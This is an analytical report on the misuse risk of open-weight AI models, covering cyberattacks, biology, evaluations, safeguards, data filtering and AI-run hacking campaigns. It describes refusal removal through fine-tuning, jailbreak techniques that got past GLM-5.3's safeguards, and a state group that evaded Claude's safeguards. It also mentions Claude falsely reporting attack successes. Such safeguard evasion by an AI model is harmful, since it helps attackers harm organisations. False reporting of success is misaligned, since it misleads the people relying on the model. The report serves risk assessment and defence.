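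Small improvements to an agent can also be very cheap. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) gave an imagined attacker the equivalent of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or $16 at GMI Cloud's price. That was enough to significantly improve the agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles. Refining the agent's instructions helped more than repeating the same attempt, so a test that only allows repeated attempts can underestimate an attacker. The gains were largest where the agent could start over after each failure, which a live network may not allow.

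### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Further training is the most expensive thing a user might add. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much such training could achieve. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had good training software, relevant data and at least $1 million for computing. Acting as this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

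The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than an open-weight DeepSeek model that could also search the web. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

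After training on 264 puzzles, the hacking version did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error and o3 still scored higher. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

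The training achieved so little because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, which left no refusals to remove, and because web searches rarely helped. Most failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field. In biology, a model at that level would give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI released the model partly because of these results.

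OpenAI was judging its own product, but it had better training methods than almost any attacker would. A larger weakness is that the team had fairly little training data and used simple agent software, so a determined attacker might have got further. The team also did not further train the other open-weight models in the comparison, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

### Whether the study's conclusions still hold

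The comparison with o3 is now out of date. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in CAISI's cyber tests without any extra training, and Opus 4.6 came out ten months after o3. Someone who downloads a 2026 model for free gets far more hacking ability than OpenAI's team got from gpt-oss with an attacker's budget of $1 million or more.

GLM-5.3's progress at building exploits is evidence against the broader idea that further training adds little to cyber skill. Its score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests general work on a computer, also rose from 4.6 to 28.3, KrASIA reports. This fits Wallace and colleagues' explanation that poor general working habits limited gpt-oss. If that explanation is right, gpt-oss needed training more like Z.ai's broader practice tasks than hacking puzzles.

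But Z.ai is an AI developer with its own engineers. An outsider with $1 million might not be able to repeat its training, especially on a model about six times the size of gpt-oss. Outsiders may also have less to add once a developer has trained a model thoroughly. So the study could still be right that an attacker gains little from extra cyber training, even though developers can gain a great deal.

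The biology result may be more worrying for newer models. Most of gpt-oss's gain came from removing refusals and adding web search, and neither requires teaching the model much new biology. The same changes could make a model that already knows more biology more dangerous than gpt-oss. Repeating the study with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would show how much more.

OpenAI's reasoning also has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Each new open-weight model may add little to the danger from existing ones, yet a long series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a major step. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

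### The Firefox and Chrome experiment

An experiment in autumn 2026 shows what people can do with a recent open-weight model without training it further. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's public code before users receive the updated browser, so attackers have a short time to exploit the flaws. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this against the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

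The model succeeded against all six versions, each time building a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. The computing for each version cost about $1,000, and the fastest success took 12 hours. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the researchers gave the model a few simple tools and one opening instruction, and that it then worked without further help.

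The six successes are not independent evidence, because GLM-5.3 also relied on the same previously unknown flaw in every attempt against the most recent versions, rediscovering it each time. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later versions should be harder to attack.

The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker might skip some of the research but would still need somewhere to test the exploits. Most of this is a one-time cost, so it matters much less to a group that plans many attacks or to someone who obtains another person's set-up.

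Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on computing there too. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. The failure does show that money can't always make up for what a model or its user lacks. We can't tell from this result whether GLM-5.3 was incapable of the attack or the researchers failed to bring out an ability it had.

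### How much skill the user needs

Until recently, only specialists could have done what GLM-5.3 did to Firefox, but Anthropic reports that frontier models have largely removed the need for that expertise. Anthropic's Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. This doesn't mean it is less capable than GLM-5.3, which only had to find one way into each version and could choose among the available fixes.

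The researchers who ran the Firefox experiment built the test environment, set a goal whose success was easy to check, and learned from their early tests, but they didn't write the exploits or guide the model while it worked. A competent software engineer could probably do this preparation, but most people could not. The researchers designed the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, which is a fair description of the final attacks but a less accurate one of the preparation.

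In 2025, OpenAI's specialists could hardly improve gpt-oss's hacking, even with training methods that few attackers have. A year later, GLM-5.3 needed only $1,000 of computing and one instruction to attack a real browser. The tasks were different, but the most likely explanation is that the newer model was much more capable to begin with. Skill and money seem to help most when a task is close to the limit of what the model can do. The user has to add little for tasks well below that limit, and even a large budget may achieve nothing on tasks far above it, as may have happened with Chrome.

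The claim that a downloaded model is not yet a usable capability becomes less true with each generation. It was reasonable for hacking with gpt-oss in 2025, but for GLM-5.3 it holds only for harder targets or for users who can't set up an agent.

### How standard tests can mislead

Standard tests may underestimate what determined users can do with a model because testers usually limit how long it can work. The table compares some of these limits with those in the Firefox experiment.

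| Test | Limit on each attempt |
|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens |
| CAISI's hacking puzzles | 1 million tokens, with input counted at a discount |
| CAISI's version of ExploitBench | 300 messages |
| AISI's simulated network attack | 100 million tokens |
| Epoch AI's Firefox experiment | 48 hours |

Using 2.5 million tokens of GLM-5.2 costs about $1.15 at the price AISI gives. The Firefox attacks cost several hundred times as much per version, but $1,000 is a small sum for a criminal group.

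In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how token limits affect the scores of up to 12 closed models on seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they allowed 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. Larger budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including cybersecurity. Newer models reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a fixed limit can increasingly understate what the best models can do.

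The same may not be true of every open-weight model, since extra computing did little for gpt-oss in Wallace and colleagues' tests. In McFadyen and colleagues' cyber tests, the model also received feedback from the software on whether it had succeeded. An attacker can often get similar feedback by trying an exploit on a private copy of the program. Laboratory advice is harder to check, so extra computing may help less in biology.

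In a standard test, the tester writes a precise question, supplies the right tools and checks the answer, while a casual user has to do all of this alone. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They conclude that benchmarks may overestimate a model's usefulness to untrained people, while their own laboratory trial may underestimate what more proficient beginners could achieve. Zhang and colleagues also think that the beginners in their study, who often scored lower than the models did alone, were not using the models as well as they could.

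This gap is probably narrower for cyberattacks than for biology, because an agent that needs only one instruction gives its user fewer chances to make mistakes. In the laboratory, a beginner has to interpret each result and carry out the next step by hand.

These errors affect estimates of when models become dangerous more than estimates of the lag between open and closed models. The measured lag stayed the same when AISI raised the budget for its short cyber tasks. If testers underestimate both kinds of model equally, both may become dangerous earlier than their scores suggest. Users can also retrain an open-weight model in ways that a closed developer would not allow, and standard tests usually leave this out.

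McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results for a range of computing budgets instead of a single score. Low-budget results show what people with few resources could do, and high-budget results show what a well-funded group could do.

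## Safeguards before and after a model's weights are public

Someone who downloads an open-weight model is limited mainly by hardware, software and skill. A customer of a closed model is also limited by the developer, who decides which abilities to make available and to whom. A dangerous ability can therefore exist for months before the public can use it freely, and that may only become possible when an open-weight model matches the closed one.

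### Two dates for the same ability

The usable lag is the time between when some model first has a dangerous ability and when anyone can use that ability without limits. The capability lag ends earlier, when a follower has a model with the same ability, whether or not the follower shares that model.

The two lags are equal if the closed model's safeguards hold and the follower publishes an unrestricted model immediately. The usable lag is shorter if the closed model's safeguards fail, because people can then misuse that model without waiting for a follower. The usable lag is longer if the follower keeps its weights private, or if it weakens the dangerous skill before publishing them, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

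For exploit-building, the capability lag was 129 days, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview to that of GLM-5.3. It took 143 days for the weights to become available, because Z.ai published them only on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*. Both figures are slightly generous to GLM-5.3, which does not quite match Mythos Preview.

Barry's lag of six to seven months measures how far Z.ai trails its competitors in cyber ability. Most people could never use Mythos Preview, so to estimate how much the release of GLM-5.3 added to what attackers could do, one has to compare it with the best models they could already use freely, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Neither had achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, though GLM-5.2 could already build some working exploits. By Z.ai's figures, which KIberblick reports, GLM-5.2 completed 29 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, and GLM-5.3 completed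 105.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe applies similar reasoning to the weaker GLM-5.2. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a privately run AI agent could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. On this view, a moderately capable model that anyone can run matters more than a stronger one that only vetted companies can use. This is plausible for crimes that don't require new exploits, but less so for attacks on well-protected software, where GLM-5.2 fell short.

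Published test scores tend to hide the difference between the two dates. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters used in the public products. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, describe Anthropic's Mythos 5 as Claude Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed. They report a score of 83.8% for Mythos 5 on the flaw-finding test CyberGym. KIberblick gives the same score for Fable 5, even though the two products are very different for someone trying to attack a system.

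### What remains after release

AISI points out that a developer permanently loses several safety measures when it publishes a model's weights. The table shows what happens to the main ones.

| Protection | Closed model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can monitor requests | Only hosting companies can monitor, and only their own customers |
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the developer's servers | Users with their own copy can leave them out |
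| Identity checks and account bans | Possible | Impossible for private copies |
| Repairing or withdrawing the model | Possible at any time | Existing copies stay in use |
| Trained refusals | Stay in place | Present at first, but removable |
| Leaving hazardous text out of training | Stays in place | Stays in place unless someone trains the model further |

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its trained refusals. The protection in the last row is therefore the only one that might take an attacker much effort to overcome, and even that one may take little.

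A developer can withdraw access to a closed model after release, but no one can recall a model's weights once they are public. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. One day later Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which no government can now take back.

A licence can still impose conditions on people who download a model, but GLM-5.3's licence has few. It permits private use, further training and commercial use. According to ITHome's report on *GLM-5.3*, only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service must pass a security review. That condition exempts nearly everyone except the largest cloud companies, and criminals would ignore a stricter one.

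### How safeguards did in tests

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests that the model's refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. In one test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known prompts for getting round refusals, and its answers then tended to contain less relevant detail.

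In a second test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks with no openly malicious purpose. The model never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. Its true refusal rate on such tasks is probably low, but ten tasks are too few to show that it is zero. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still go ten tasks without refusing about 6% of the time.

Attackers don't have to reveal their purpose, so even a well-trained model often can't tell whether a request to build an exploit comes from a criminal or from someone testing their own company's defences. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once people have the weights.

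GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but CAISI tested the American models as sold to the public, with any filters switched on. This compares the products fairly, but it doesn't show that the American models themselves are better trained to refuse, because filters may have blocked some answers. If the developers published the weights, any filters would be gone.

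CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower limit on misuse because it varied only the prompts. UK AISI also met little resistance from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model sometimes refused short cyber tasks, mainly those that involved analysing programs without their source code, but the refusals didn't stop the institute from completing its tests.

The largest published difference in safeguards is between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's models. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but none of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques and knows its defences well, so others may still be able to get past Claude's safeguards. The GLM-5.3 figures are easier to trust because anyone can download the model and repeat the test. They also agree with SaferAI's finding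 that the model's predecessor refused nothing.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But the screening and monitoring protect only services that run them, so a private copy of GLM-5.3 comes with only the trained refusals.

If these results are typical, safeguards on closed models delay misuse, though nobody has measured by how much. A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts will still let a persistent attacker through eventually if the attempts are independent and the developer never closes the account. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Monitoring and bans matter because they can stop the attacker after far fewer attempts.

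### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Refusal training discourages a model from using hazardous knowledge it already has. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning it, by removing hazardous text from the training data before pretraining. If this worked well, general capability could spread without dangerous capabilities, and a trailing developer's model could match the leading models on ordinary tests while having little knowledge of weapons.

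*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with different amounts of biological text removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3. To filter the text, a simple program flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small AI model then judged whether the flagged documents dealt with hazardous biology. The strictest version skipped this check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection.

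The filter used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training and caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so many documents may have had effects that these tests don't detect.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, but had to fix the test first. Someone who always picked the longest of its four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model can't compare the answers. On that harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing.

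Filtering was also much harder to undo than safeguards added after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with those safeguards. They also did not gain the missing knowledge when the researchers trained them on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model to its own documents.

This is not much protection in absolute terms. The further training used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 as many as each model's original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing.

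That price is for an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text may be the main obstacle. WMDP, which includes a collection of fairly harmless stand-in documents, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and assembling truly hazardous material would take rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering protects best against people who know little biology, because a group that could collect the right papers and judge their quality would have less need of the model's knowledge.

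Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues, with help from Claude, wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstracts. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics, reduced this ability, but no combination of defences resisted every attack the researchers tried.

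They argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document could read it without a model. This is only partly convincing, since a filtered model might still explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone. In the trial of computer-based biology tasks, beginners with models seemed to gain mainly from help in finding and interpreting information, and OpenAI's gpt-oss improved in biology partly because it could search the web.

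To go further than filtering, the researchers also added deliberately false biology to the training text. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous knowledge, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

### Whether filtering works better in larger models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far from the frontier, so its value for today's followers depends on whether its results hold in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues studied the effect of size in biology models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

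Filtering became more selective as models grew. On a task of predicting the effects of mutations, the largest filtered model kept 99% of the benefit of greater size for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found the same trend in language models, the larger of which covered models of up to 5 billion parameters. However, most of the loss in performance on viral proteins was in a single family of viruses, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference.

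Undoing the filter also took more computing in larger models. Restoring the lost ability took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) for a model with 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 for one with 3 billion. A model 20 times as large needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing. But restoring the largest model cost only about $80. If costs kept rising at that rate, restoring a model ten times larger would cost about $700 to $2,400, which a small group could easily afford. This is a long extrapolation from one kind of model, and it again assumes that the attacker has the missing data.

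A newer method, described in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), actively suppresses a subject while training the model on filtered text. The tests used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker would have needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore its medical knowledge as after filtering alone. Twenty times $100 is still only $2,000, but needing 20 times as much specialised text could be a serious obstacle in a narrow field where little exists.

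Filtering seems much less promising against cyberattacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a very narrow scientific topic or a general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to obey harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion. It is an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two draw on nearly the same knowledge.

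GLM-5.3 is another reason to doubt that filtering is enough. It became good at exploits by practicing tasks in post-training, which no filter on the pretraining text would have removed. A developer could leave those tasks out, but the model would then be somewhat worse at finding software flaws, a skill customers want. The case for filtering is therefore strongest in biology, where a model can't easily make up for missing text by practicing on tasks that are checked automatically.

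*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that closed developers could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. The developer could make the full model by teaching the filtered one the missing material at a reasonable cost, instead of training two models from scratch. If the filtered model's weights were public, however, a well-funded attacker might be able to afford the same training.

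*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous knowledge in the training text but placing a marker before it, so that the model learns to treat it separately. In its experiments, models that retained more of the hazardous field refused more precisely. This approach would suit a closed model, whose developer controls the marker, but it would be a poor choice for an open-weight model, because anyone who got past the refusals could still reach the knowledge.

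It is hard to tell how widely developers filter. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering, but none said exactly what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked. GLM-5.2's high score on practical virology suggests that Z.ai did not remove much of that subject. Even if most followers did filter, an attacker would choose the best model from a developer that did not.

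### Staged release

Developers can also influence the second date by deciding when to publish and who gets access first. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, during which it gave selected partners early access and said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

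The delay accounts for 14 of the 143 days. It gave Z.ai time to test the model and its partners time to look for flaws, but the limits on sensitive functions could not last beyond it. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model afterwards. The company also published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the main one. The available reports don't give cyber scores for the smaller model, so it is unclear whether releasing it undermined the precaution.

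Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos models have no fixed end, but they can protect the public only until a competitor publishes a comparable model. For Mythos Preview, that took less than five months. Z.ai's delay differs mainly in that Z.ai itself decided when to end it.

### The dispute over open weights

The main argument against publishing the weights of a highly capable model is that nobody can undo the release if the safety tests turn out to be wrong. The Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3, for example, badly underestimated the model. Three days after the announcement of GLM-5.3, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells closed models, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

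Z.ai argues that restricting the best models leaves defence to a few companies and their chosen partners, while maintainers of free software and small security teams go without those models. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. A closed developer could do the same, but only public weights let defenders work without anyone's permission.

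In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. American models declined to help because of their safeguards, so the company used GLM-5.2, whose weights are public. The case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders when they can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because a closed developer could have solved the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, if it could verify them fast enough during an emergency.

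UK AISI lists further benefits that don't depend on cybersecurity. Organisations can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety research. A general refusal to publish weights would remove these benefits, but most would remain if developers instead filtered out a narrow dangerous field before release, which is why filtering appeals to people on both sides of the dispute.

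Much of the disagreement is about how much one developer can achieve by withholding a model's weights. Doing so delays the spread of the model's capabilities only until anyone releases a comparable model without restrictions. Suppose three developers can train a model with a dangerous skill, and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping the weights private. The chance that all three do is 0.8³, or 51%. With ten such developers, it would be 11%. In reality, the decisions aren't independent, because developers watch one another, and one company's choice could make the others more cautious or more eager to release.

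An article in Lawfare concludes from this kind of reasoning that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle. It recommends that governments put less effort into mandatory safeguards and export bans and more into securing their systems, to prepare for a world where everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. GLM-5.3 did not make that possible. It scored well below Mythos 5 at exploit-building and, by KIberblick's account, takes up at least 217 gigabytes. The article may be right that restrictions will eventually fail, but even one that lasts only five months gives defenders time to improve their security.

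## From available capability to actual attacks

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026, and by late November several governments had reported a surge in cyberattacks that used AI. The timing is consistent with open-weight models causing the surge, but it doesn't show that they did, because new attack software also appeared that summer and criminals kept finding ways to use closed models.

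### The rise in cyberattacks since September

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributes much of the rise to attack frameworks. These programs direct an AI model through the stages of a break-in, and their makers originally intended them for authorised security testing. Attackers run them on cheap open models, or on closed models reached through illegal resellers. Martin does not estimate how much each contributed to the rise.

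The dates are also inconclusive. ARTEX, the framework that has attracted the most attention, came out in July, and the FBI has traced its misuse back to at least August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). GLM-5.3's weights became public only on 28 August, so some of the early attackers probably used another model.

The NCSC found that the attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses, with tools that typical attackers already had. The agents make these attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper per target. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity. Most of the attacks are easy to detect, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

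The rise therefore doesn't seem to depend on skill at building exploits, where GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. A weaker model can look for forgotten access keys and unpatched flaws on thousands of systems. Any damage from newly built exploits would be additional.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the record number of flaws software makers were fixing. This could be consistent with the announcement, because attackers can hit more organisations without using any of the newly found flaws. But the agency now dates the rise in attacks to September, which suggests officials need about two months to recognise such a change. A government that waited for attack statistics before preparing would lose much of a four-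 or five-month lag.

Japan has better numbers on breaches but weaker evidence about AI's role in them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), companies reported 830 breaches to the country's privacy regulator in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from about seven a day between April and September. Some of this increase may come from the way the regulator counts, since one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. In a case Anthropic investigated, criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Four attacks of that size could account for almost all of the 830 reports.

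*Double Trouble* says AI tools are believed to be behind many of the Japanese breaches, but it gives no count. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* mentions that Chinese-developed AI may have been used. The increase in reports is well documented, but its connection to open-weight models is still only suspected.

American investigators can identify AI more directly, because ARTEX often leaves recognisable traces. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using such tools since at least October against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. According to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, the notice lists 102 internet addresses tied to the activity but names no victims. It also doesn't give a number of incidents. ThreatRoundup adds that people still choose the targets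 and supervise the attacks.

The warning came weeks after outages at Microsoft and several federal agencies. Officials attributed most of the outages to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The outages are therefore not clear evidence of AI attacks.

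Other breaches have a firmer connection to AI. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that investigations have linked attack frameworks to recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has responded to many such incidents. But the frameworks can run on open or closed models, so traces of a framework such as ARTEX don't show which kind of model the attacker used.

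An Italian case comes closest to implicating a follower's technology. Italy's cybersecurity agency found a campaign that ran six cooperating agents through DeepSeek Harness, agent software made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours, and the agency said that such frameworks give inexperienced attackers a reach they rarely had before. But the attackers' use of DeepSeek's software doesn't prove which model they ran on it.

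ARTEX also shows that withdrawing a tool achieves little once people have copies. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after ARTEX left GitHub. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

### Misuse of closed models by states and criminals

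The best-documented cases of AI-run attacks involve a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work against about 30 organisations, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the targets included government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and that the attackers got into a small number of them. Claude sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened, so the attackers had to check its results. The group got past Claude's safeguards, so it didn't have to wait for an open-weight model to become as capable.

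Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four of them.

| Group | Main uses of Claude | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Researching targets, phishing, sorting stolen data, rebuilding malware after detection | More than 20 organisations targeted; email taken from at least eight; over 300,000 identity records stolen |
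| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching for unknown flaws, reconnaissance, break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted and at least three breached |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective | Finding and using stolen credentials, copying data in bulk | Over a terabyte taken from one company; data of about 200 customers taken through another |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Building an exploit, managing agents, reviewing code | At least four websites breached with the exploit; about 140,000 records taken from a political campaign platform |

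The target counts overstate the damage because they include organisations that the attackers only scanned or planned to attack. The breaches were still serious, and some were very fast. In one, the criminals used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

All these groups used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of Fable or the Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Restrictions seem to have kept the strongest capabilities from known attackers, even while those attackers got a lot of help from ordinary products. But Anthropic is reporting on its own defences and can count only the misuse it detects.

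Stolen access keys make identity checks less useful. For a month, the hacktivist used only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and some of the ShinyHunters criminals switched to their victims' keys during a break-in. Requests made with stolen keys appear to the developer to come from a legitimate customer.

Published accounts of Iranian and North Korean use describe more modest help. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini models more than any other country's state-backed groups did, mostly to research targets and write phishing material. It concluded that Gemini made attackers more productive without giving them new abilities. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, earning money for their government. Some of Anthropic's 2026 cases also have ties to Iran and Yemen, according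 to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

These reports can't show whether open or closed models do more harm. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid its monitoring. Closed models will therefore make up a larger share of published cases than of actual misuse.

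### Intent, organisation and targets

Most people who could do harm with these models don't want to. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* observes that doctors know how to poison people and many virus researchers know how to make a weapon, yet murderous experts are very rare. It suggests that long training also instils an ethical code, which people miss if they get the same skills from an AI model. If so, the good behaviour of today's experts is a poor guide to what new users will do. Or perhaps few people of any kind want to kill on a large scale, in which case easier access would add fewer attackers than the number of downloads suggests.

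Criminals mostly want money, and a disaster would bring them more police attention than profit. States have to consider retaliation. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Criminals could therefore have a model capable of catastrophic attacks for years and use it almost entirely for theft.

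Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that many criminals had not adopted AI because access was restricted, costs were high and they lacked reasons to change their methods. By July all three barriers were starting to weaken, in part because open-weight models were approaching the cyber skills of closed ones.

Attackers also need some organisation. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that the frameworks are free but criminals are still working out how to run them. On Russian-language forums, people ask for tutors and offer to work unpaid to learn. Gray is watching for services that handle everything for a paying customer, as some ransomware groups already do, because these would let people who can't run an agent buy an attack.

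The skill that makes attackers dangerous may also be changing. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out for how they coordinated the AI's work, and no longer for their technical skill.

The choice of target also makes a large difference. Suppose one organisation in a hundred is vulnerable to a certain attack. A thief whose agents try 1,000 organisations will find about ten to rob. Someone who wants to shut down one particular power company has a 1% chance, or less if the company is better defended than average. A sevenfold rise in data breaches therefore doesn't imply a sevenfold rise in the risk of a catastrophic attack.

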